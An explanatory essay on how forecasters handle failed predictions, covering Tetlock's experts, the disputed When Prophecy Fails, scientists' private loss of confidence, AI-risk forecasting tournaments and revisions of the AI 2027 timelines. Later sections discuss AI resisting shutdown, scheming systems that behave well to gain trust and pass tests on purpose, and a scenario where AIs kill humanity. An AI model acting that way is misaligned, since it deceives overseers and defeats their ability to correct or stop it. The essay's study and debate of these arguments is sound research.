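Climate modelers could lower their top scenario in a scheduled update, without anyone having to admit a mistake. Most people whose forecasts fail have no such routine. Some explain the failure away and keep believing, while others lose confidence but don't say so. Researchers have studied both responses among political experts, religious believers and scientists, and more recently among forecasters who disagree about AI.

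### "It almost went my way"

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events for almost 20 years. Each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, according to Jason Collins's notes on the book, *Expert Political judgment*. According to the bookseller Herder, 284 experts made about 82,000 forecasts, which were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. The experts were also overconfident. When they were 90% sure something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

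Few of the experts Tetlock studied concluded that their theories were wrong when their forecasts failed. In a talk summarized by the Long Now Foundation (2007), he described experts who said that events had almost gone their way, or that they had made the right mistake. Others said they were wrong only about the timing, or had been unlucky, according to a chapter summary by CXO Advisory.

Tetlock judged these responses against Bayes' rule. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory and thinks a certain outcome is four times as likely under a rival theory as under their own. If that outcome occurs, the expert's confidence should fall to 50%. An expert who then decides the outcome was a fluke, about equally likely under both theories, can stay at 80%.

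Each of these defenses is sometimes true, since close elections do depend on luck. But according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, experts often excused their own wrong forecasts as near misses and almost never excused a rival's that way. Tetlock also tested whether the excuses could explain why "hedgehogs", experts who explain the world through one big idea, had forecast worse than the more eclectic "foxes". He adjusted the scoring to allow for the excuses, but no adjustment closed the gap.

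The most tempting defense for someone who warns of catastrophes is that they made the "right mistake" by overestimating the danger, because a missed disaster usually does more harm than a false alarm. That can justify taking precautions against a 5% risk, but it cannot justify reporting the risk as 50%, and it did not justify the margin of safety in Sagan's published temperatures.

### The flood that did not come

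*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the best-known source for the claim that failure can make believers more committed. The three men and several paid observers joined the followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said extraterrestrials had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954. Flying saucers, she said, would rescue her group first. When no saucer came, she reported a new message saying God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, believers who had avoided publicity then contacted the press and began seeking converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and try to reduce the conflict.

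*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) disputes the book's account of what happened before and after the prophecy failed. Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines from the time.

The group had been recruiting for months. In August 1954, Charles Laughead, one of Martin's main followers, sent editors a letter about the prophecy. The book reports that apparently nobody published it, but a magazine printed it in September. The researchers' notes from before the flood date describe members "working, pounding, and forcing" to persuade five teenage boys that they would be saved. The book also treats similar events differently depending on their date. In early December, a cemetery-plot salesman listened to Martin's teachings for over an hour, yet the book still describes recruitment then as minimal. On December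 18, an Air Force sergeant had a similar conversation, which the book cites as an example of active recruiting.

Riecken also influenced events on the night he was there to observe. Martin's followers believed he had a special spiritual role, and he encouraged them. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, left the house, and told Laughead that he was struggling to believe. Laughead replied at length that he himself had given up too much to doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin then wrote the hopeful message that became central to *When Prophecy Fails*.

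The group broke up afterwards. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later attracted new students, but the 24 volumes of teachings they compiled do not defend or even describe the prediction. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted or that they kept promoting the prophecy.

Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that its authors knew it. Kelly's evidence about recruiting is strong, but parts of the original account hold up. The group switched from turning most reporters away to calling them, which Kelly suggests was because members had been busy preparing for the saucers and then wanted to answer the mockery. Kelly also accepts that they acted for several days as if they still believed. Martin's 1955 statement was not a straightforward admission. She had repeatedly sent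 her followers into the yard to meet the saucers, so she was changing her forecast after it failed, much as Tetlock's experts did. She and the Laugheads also kept their wider belief in messages from space.

Studies of other groups give little support to the idea that failure strengthens belief. A Pentecostal group studied in 1962 did not start seeking converts after its prophecy failed. A Baha'i group studied in 1983 lost members and conviction. Two influential reviews nevertheless concluded that religious groups often survive failed prophecies. In a separate 2025 paper, Kelly objected that surviving groups are easier to find than ones that dissolved. Of the five surviving groups listed in one review, two had broken up immediately, one had lost many members, and nobody could verify what happened to another.

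At most, this research supports the view that people may rationalize a failure for a while, especially when they are with others, and may keep a broad worldview after dropping a specific prediction. The theory of cognitive dissonance covers more than this one case, and *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes a report in The Debrief that not everyone thinks Kelly's arguments overturn the theory.

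### Losing confidence in private

Scientists who stop believing one of their own results often tell nobody. The psychologist Julia Rohrer and colleagues tried to change that with the Loss-of-Confidence Project, described in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021). They invited researchers to explain publicly why they no longer trusted one of their published findings, and collected 13 statements from across psychology. The problems included p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

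Rohrer and colleagues then ran an anonymous survey across several fields to find out why so few people had come forward. Almost half of the respondents had lost confidence in a finding they had published, Rohrer reported in Social Science Space, but few had said so publicly. The sample was not representative, and researchers who had lost confidence in a finding may have been more likely to respond, so the rate among all scientists could differ. The survey does show that many researchers will admit doubts anonymously that they have not shared with their readers.

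Some respondents who had lost confidence in a finding did not announce it because they feared how others would see them or worried about hurting their coauthors' feelings, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Others did not know how to announce it, or thought it unnecessary because hardly anyone had noticed the finding. Advocates of a famous catastrophe scenario can rarely give that last reason, but they also face the problem of how to announce a change. There is no standard procedure for withdrawing a warning made in a book or an interview, as there is for retracting a paper.

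Rohrer hopes the project will show researchers that correcting themselves "isn't that big of a deal". Two other studies suggest that the fear of doing so is exaggerated. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (2015), Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg gave 281 scientists hypothetical cases. The scientists overestimated how much a failed replication would damage a researcher's reputation, and they thought better of researchers who admitted being wrong than of those who didn't. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that after a retraction, citations of the authors' earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year. The loss disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves.

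People who report their own errors may have been more trusted to begin with, so the second result does not prove that admitting errors protects them. Both studies also concern how scientists judge other scientists. When a campaigner withdraws a warning, opponents will quote the admission for years, and neither study measured that harm.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Tetlock later helped to found the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records on short-range questions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The two groups did little to persuade each other,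 and at the end the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Critics suggested that the superforecasters had not understood the arguments, or that the two sides had not talked enough. To test these explanations, the institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It had 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarize the other's views and then look for "cruxes", which are questions, usually to be settled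 by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates.

The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI that spring, which was unrelated to the skeptics' arguments. Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap, because in a final survey each side could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side did.

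Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the best 33. One of the strongest was whether evaluators would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a demonstration like that would shift their views. Concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Yet for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

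Part of the reason is arithmetic. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of an informative question for someone at 25%. The answer has a 20% chance of being yes, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of being no, which would raise it to 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

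By the same rule, a skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of it ever rising to 1%. Even a perfectly open-minded person who starts with a very low estimate therefore cannot consistently expect to change it much, though a surprising answer could still move them a long way.

The disagreement also depended on assumptions that no question about 2030 could test. The skeptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large animals when humans arrived. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. However, the groups gave similar chances that AI would cause extinction or certain other severe harms within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

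Other collaborations between opponents also tend to produce modest changes of mind. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars who had designed and run studies with their critics (*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*). About 34% said that somebody had changed their mind, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". All 29 came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so the figures probably overstate how often such collaborations change minds.

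### Who had the better record?

The early results of the 2022 tournament could have embarrassed the superforecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. AI had progressed much faster than most participants expected, and the superforecasters had been further off than the experts.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
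|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The observed score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The observed score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each row, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are not independent, because a general speed-up in AI would raise all four scores together. The evidence for the experts' view of AI progress is therefore probably much closer in strength to that of a single row than to the ratio of about 65 to 1 produced by multiplying all four.

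Even strong evidence about the speed of progress would not show how dangerous AI is. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. Both sides can therefore acknowledge the results without changing their estimates for 2100, though a skeptic whose low estimate depended on slow progress has good reason to raise it.

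The best way to find out whether people change their views is to ask the same people again. The institute now runs a continuing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question first asked in summer 2025, so that revisions would be recorded even if nobody announced them. According to *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the panel's experts see a 0.3% chance that AI will be involved in a catastrophe by 2030, and a 2% chance by 2050. The earlier forecasts were for 2100, so these figures do not show that experts have become less worried.

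Some forecasters correct themselves without a panel. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared his March 2025 projections with what had happened since and concluded that they were too slow. He also found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. This public correction was probably easy to make, because critics had accused Todd of believing the hype and he was admitting that he had expected too little progress, whereas withdrawing a warning would mean conceding something to those critics.

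### Personal motives and group motives

Among the personal motives, concern for reputation has the best evidence. Researchers cite it when asked why they kept quiet, and they admit more in anonymous surveys than in public. But it explains why people keep quiet better than why they don't change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published their participants' forecasts under aliases, which should have reduced the fear of public embarrassment, and the estimates still hardly moved.

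Identity could explain that better, and it fits the way Tetlock's experts excused themselves but not their rivals. The evidence is moderate at best, because people can also disagree for a long time just because they start from different assumptions about how the world works. Laughead's speech seems to show someone too invested to doubt, but he gave it after Riecken had asked him for reassurance. The evidence about income is weaker still, because scientists who fear for their careers may be thinking of money, standing or both, and none of these studies separates the two.

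Among the group motives, allies clearly matter, but it is less clear why. In the AI project, one of the most informative questions for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people would see a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information. But loyalty would produce the same answers, so the study could not distinguish between the two explanations.

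None of these studies tested whether funding affects revisions. The dispute over nuclear winter suggests that researchers' conclusions often correlate with their institutions, but researchers may also choose employers and funders who already share their views. Open Philanthropy, which funded the AI project, helped choose its concerned participants. That may have affected which views the project included, but it does not show that anyone changed a forecast to please the funder.

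The evidence that advocates fear helping their opponents comes mostly from what people have said in particular disputes. Michael Mann, for example, objected that opponents of emissions cuts were using Hausfather's criticism of RCP8.5. Such statements are good evidence that the fear exists, but they don't show how many revisions it prevents. Researchers could measure that by asking advocates for two estimates, one in confidence and one for publication, and telling some of them that their opponents will read the published one.

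## What happens when a scenario has a date attached?

Some of Tetlock's experts said they had been wrong only about timing. That excuse works less well when the date is the best-known part of the warning. The year 2000 computer bug had a fixed date. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or delivery dates. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, raised the alarm in a 1993 magazine article, "Doomsday 2000". Companies and governments later spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs.

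In early 1999 de Jager declared that the repairs had gone far enough to avoid the worst. Some people who were preparing for a general collapse accused him of selling out. When January 1, 2000 passed quietly, many others decided the threat had been a hoax.

The quiet passing of January 1, 2000 didn't settle who was right about Y2K, because the day would have been quiet whether the warnings had worked or had been a false alarm. Skeptics pointed to countries such as Italy and South Korea, which spent far less and had little more trouble. That was better evidence, but those countries also benefited from corrected software that manufacturers sold everywhere. De Jager's revision was more informative than the quiet day because he made it months before the deadline and based it on the state of the repairs.

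The calendar set that deadline, so people argued only about the damage. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had to forecast the date as well.

### The most likely year and the median

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027 on April 3, 2025. They said they were aiming for accuracy and offered prizes for rival scenarios. In their scenario, AI agents take over all programming at the leading AI company in 2027, then take over AI research, and each generation builds a more capable one. By the end of the year they have built superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. In one ending, the AIs kill everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centers. The other, in which people slow AI development, is more hopeful.

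In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note saying that 2027 had been its most likely year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually everything, and that its median forecasts were somewhat later. A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster sees a 50% chance of the event. When the scenario was published, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

The most likely date and the median date differ because development can run late by much more than it can run early. Suppose AI has to pass through three stages, each with a 50% chance of taking 6 months, a 30% chance of taking 12 and a 20% chance of taking 24. A scenario that uses the most likely length for each stage takes 18 months in total, which has only a 12.5% chance of being right. The most likely total is 24 months, and the median is 36. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time,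 a method that tends to produce an early date even if every step is reasonable.

### Four revisions in eleven months

The main milestone is now the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives median dates for this milestone in every row but the last.

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
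|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | A new model in which AI speeds up AI research less in the early stages |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Coding ability grew faster than expected |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on programmers' productivity and company revenue |
| November 2026 | 2027, for a more advanced milestone | 2027, for the same milestone | Evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic |

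According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the first revision came more from improvements to the model than from new evidence. The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, though many of its inputs were still intuitive guesses. Lifland had distrusted the old model all along and had a median of 2030 when the model gave December 2028, so Lifland's own forecast moved by only about two years. Kokotajlo felt intuitively that coding automation could not be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

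Three months later Kokotajlo moved his forecast most of the way back to where it had been. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, relied mainly on estimates by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, of the length of coding tasks an AI can complete. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months and now thought it was doubling every 4. He also lowered the task length he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Unlike the faster doubling, which was measured, it was a judgment about how capable an automated coder has to be.

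### Dividing by the pace

Because *AI 2027* attaches dates to many numerical predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, could also measure how fast events were moving relative to the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation, for example, reached $500 billion in October 2025, about six months after the scenario was published. The scenario had allowed only two months, so the pace was about a third. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the best score rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85%.

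The overall figure in February was about 65%. To turn it into a date, divide the time a step takes in the scenario by the pace. If coding automation arrives in January 2027 in the story, that is 21 months after publication, and superintelligence at the end of the year is about 33 months after:

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

By August the authors had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, which puts coding automation between March and October 2027. Todd found a similar pattern among the heads of AI companies, whose six-month predictions tended to take six to 18 months to come true.

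The method is simple and can be checked, but the overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories of prediction, and a mean of 75% or a median of 84% by treating every prediction separately. METR's task length also had two possible baselines, because the team had shared a faulty graph. Task length was growing at 66% of the pace in that graph and 104% of the pace in a corrected one.

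Dividing by a constant also assumes that events are unfolding as the scenario described, only more slowly. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the authors' own estimates put that speed-up far behind schedule. One critic calculated that it was only 17% of what they had predicted, and said the 65% mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data center construction. The team replied that AI company revenue, which is closer to real usefulness, had since exceeded the scenario's forecast.

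Test scores are also weak evidence about the date because they can't do much to settle who is right if people who expect different dates predict the same scores. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed 421 people's forecasts about AI in 2025. The median forecasts were nearly exact on two tests, FrontierMath (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved) and RE-Bench, which measures machine learning research skills. The forecasters expected three AI companies' annualized revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Those who expected AI to match human workers by 2030 forecast the test scores about as accurately as those who expected it later.

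### "From 2027 to 2034"

Newspapers covered the December model in January. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It contrasted 2027 with a new date in the early 2030s for autonomous coding and gave 2034 for superintelligence. It also mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had expected a later date.

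AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects to five articles, including ones in *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*. Some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Four compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a date the new model produced from median inputs, which is a different kind of number. The same four attributed the forecast on the project's website to Kokotajlo, but the site used Lifland's more cautious assumptions by default.

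Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Comparing medians with medians therefore gives delays of about three and four years, while a headline that goes from 2027 to 2034 suggests seven. The authors accepted some of the blame for the confusion, because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new most likely year.

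In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still repeated the mistaken report that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast "from 2027 to 2034", although he had since shortened it twice. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

### Were these good revisions?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors were unusually willing to correct themselves in public. In 2025 a pseudonymous blogger showed that the graph they had shared did not represent what their model typically produced. They agreed, dropped one of their arguments for ever-faster growth and paid the blogger $500. They published both their longer and their shorter forecasts and listed their past median forecasts back to 2018, when Kokotajlo's was roughly 2070.

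The August update is harder to judge. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, and took this as "a somewhat encouraging sign". One method extrapolated METR's task lengths, and another used company revenue. The third, their favorite, used *coding uplift*, how many times faster programmers work with AI.

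A simplified version of the uplift method shows how much depends on guesses. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19:

5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

The answer would be September 2027 if current uplift were 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's employees, and spring 2030 if it were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound.

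The other two methods also require a guess about how much revenue, or how long a task, corresponds to an automated coder. The same three people made all these guesses, and they started with a rough idea of what they believed. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers, though Lifland had already seen the simplified model's result. Agreement between methods adds little confidence when they share assumptions, as with the two safety arguments for the Brookhaven collider.

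The August update also stated that the forecasts were conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, it had been unclear whether they allowed for deliberate slowdowns. The change is defensible, since a forecast of what is possible is useful to someone deciding whether to regulate, and it came before any deadline had passed. But it makes the forecasts harder to score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an AI milestone will arrive by a certain date if nobody slows down. If nobody does and the milestone doesn't arrive by then, that counts somewhat against the forecast, which gave this outcome a 40% chance. If governments did slow things down, the same outcome is almost no evidence either way.

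Scorers would therefore have to agree on whether there was a slowdown, and partial ones will cause arguments. A company might hold a model back for four months, for instance, and cite safety, cost or a shortage of chips. The authors also campaign for a slowdown, so their warning could help prevent the outcome it predicts. They could avoid most of these problems by stating in advance what would count as a slowdown.

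### The November jump

The forecasts moved again in November 2026, after METR investigated Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence behind the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

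Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the original scenario. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028.

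The new evidence moved Lifland and colleagues' forecast earlier, but it also counted against their model. In August the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be accelerating progress this much by November. For one new forecast, they kept the model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This is reasonable if one of the model's rare futures has come true, but the remaining simulations are a poor guide if the model has a deeper flaw or METR's estimate is too high. They looked for the fault without reaching a firm conclusion, and also used simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

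In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then had second thoughts. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the main cause, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and doubling it relative to the trend could by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

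Tadepalli also doubts the productivity figures. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the latest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a gain of about 1.3 times.

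These objections weaken the case for 1.7, but they do not show that AI is making little difference. Tadepalli also objects that METR studied the automation of AI research, so its report is not evidence that automated researchers would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else. People who expect that step to be slow, because it needs data from outside AI laboratories, could accept the whole report without changing their date for superintelligence.

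Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the update went in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many people were only correcting their failure to update earlier. Kokotajlo's record somewhat supports that complaint. His median for expert-level AI moved later several times in a row between early 2025 and January 2026, and his forecasts have since moved earlier three times in a row. Runs this short can happen by chance, but we would also expect them from someone who updates too little each time.

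### The price of a title

A year in a scenario's title is easy to remember, and it stays fixed when the forecast changes. The forecasters can revise their estimates every few months, but readers can still compare each new date with 2027. The forecasters made that comparison themselves in November, when they wrote in the full title of their update that the intelligence explosion would happen "in 2027 After All".

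The scenario could be graded because it contained dated predictions, and that would have been true under any title. The year in the title probably brought it more attention. Within weeks, Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview, and the neuroscientist Gary Marcus called it a "work of fiction".

If AI cannot automate all white-collar work by January 1, 2028, many people may regard the scenario as refuted. Its authors' November forecasts give that outcome a 35% to 65% chance even without a slowdown. It should therefore shift the odds toward a skeptic who had been certain of it, and away from the authors, by a factor of only about 1.5 to 3. It would also leave open whether companies can control AI that does its own research, which is the more important question and has no date. The AI Futures Project seems to think the attention a date attracts is worth the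 risk of seeming refuted, because it put a year in the title of the policy plan it published in July 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

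## Which AI risk arguments have their own proponents withdrawn or weakened?

*AI 2027* forecasts when AI will be able to do its own research. Whether such AI would turn against people is a separate question, and some researchers who helped make the case that it would turn against them have since weakened that case. Alex Turner, who went furthest, proved theorems about power-seeking machines as a doctoral student and later called the way of thinking behind them misleading. Even so, in October 2026 he told an audience in Delhi that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years.

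### Most goals favor staying switched on

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each situation. Turner and colleagues asked in 2021 what the best strategy would be for each of many reward functions.

Suppose a machine can either accept being shut down or stay on and end up in one of three rooms. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them, so in the other 18 the best strategy is to stay on.

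The theorem generalizes this to any reward function. If staying on leaves more final states reachable than shutting down does, most of the possible ways to shuffle the function's numbers among the states make staying on the better choice. With a thousand rooms, the share would be at least 99.9%.

A second theorem, in 2022, did not require the machine to follow the best possible strategy, only a decision procedure that is *retargetable*, meaning roughly that different rewards can redirect it toward different outcomes. For example, suppose the machine picks the better of two final states drawn at random from the four. Averaged over the 24 possible rankings of those states, it still accepts shutdown only a quarter of the time. But the theorem does not apply to a machine that switches itself off at a fixed time regardless of its rewards.

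Both theorems count reward functions but don't show which ones engineers will choose. An engineer who wants a machine that accepts shutdown would pick one of the six orders that favor shutdown. The theorems also don't establish whether training produces a machine that pursues its reward at all, and this second gap changed Turner's mind.

In practice, he argued, a training algorithm uses the reward to set how much it adjusts the network after each action, so actions that score better than expected become more likely. The trained network has whatever habits earned reward, but it need not represent the reward or pursue it. He thought the word "reward" had misled people because it sounds like something everyone wants. If he is right, the best strategy for a shuffled reward function does not describe any machine that people are training.

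Turner added disclaimers to the 2021 paper and said he had lost thousands of hours to the mistake. He criticized the 2022 paper less, because he thought it had some chance of applying to real systems, but he worried that publicizing it would spread the same confusion. He still admired the mathematics of both papers, but he withdrew the claim that the first was a good guide to the AI people would build.

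One critic replied that if a network trained to get the maximum reward would be dangerous, we shouldn't count on the flaws in real training to make it safe. Some programs also search for high scores directly, as game-playing systems do when they look several moves ahead. Turner accepted part of this. He thought the best opposing argument was that human brains learn partly by reinforcement, and that people often do care about something close to the reward. He also said he had raised his estimate of the danger for bad reasons and was now lowering it, but was not arguing that AI would be easy to control.

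### Counting the wrong things

Early in 2024 Turner attacked a second argument, the "counting argument" that Carlsmith had set out for expecting *scheming*. A scheming AI system behaves well in order to gain trust or power while pursuing other goals. According to the argument, an honest system needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well until people trust it. There are therefore more kinds of schemer than of honest system, so other things equal, training should be more likely to produce a schemer.

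Turner, drawing on a draft by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn to add, yet they do learn to add numbers they have not seen. Researchers had trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers. The number of rules that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. Only one of those rules gets every sum right, and only about one in 10^185,000,000 gets even half of them right.

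The counting argument fails because training does not pick rules at random. A network's behavior depends on its *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside it, and many settings of the weights can produce the same rule. Suppose 1,000 settings of a tiny network's weights fit the training data. If 900 of them produce correct addition and the other 100 each produce a different wrong rule, then 100 of the 101 possible rules are wrong, even though 90% of the settings produce the correct one.

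Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tries to find flaws in its alignment methods, agreed that counting rules proves nothing. But he said he had never counted rules, only settings of the weights or possible programs, with each extra bit of length halving a program's share of the total. His earlier comments only partly support this. Asked about a previous talk on the subject, he had said that he usually meant either the space of weights or the space of rules over all inputs, and that the two were pretty close. The addition example shows that they can be very different.

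Turner answered that counting settings would be the right approach, but that nobody understands networks well enough to do it, and Hubinger accepted this. Turner thought that weighting programs by length had even less to do with real networks. The counting argument therefore has no usable number, and Turner seems right that in its present form it should hardly change anyone's views.

The comparison with addition is less reassuring than it might seem, though. Researchers can confirm that a network has learned to add by testing it on new sums. A schemer would pass such tests on purpose, so a long record of passed tests is weaker evidence here than in arithmetic.

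Turner's conclusion was also limited to systems trained mainly to predict text and then lightly adjusted with human ratings. It excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. Some researchers who agreed with him still put the chance that the first kind of training would produce a schemer closer to 5% than 0.1%. When one of them asked about training a powerful system for a very long time to achieve results in complex environments, Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea, because people who train for agency may well get it.

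### How much power would an AI want?

Turner's theorems support a broader claim called *instrumental convergence*. It holds that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits this into three claims of increasing strength. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue it. The third is that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but most of its defenders state only the first.

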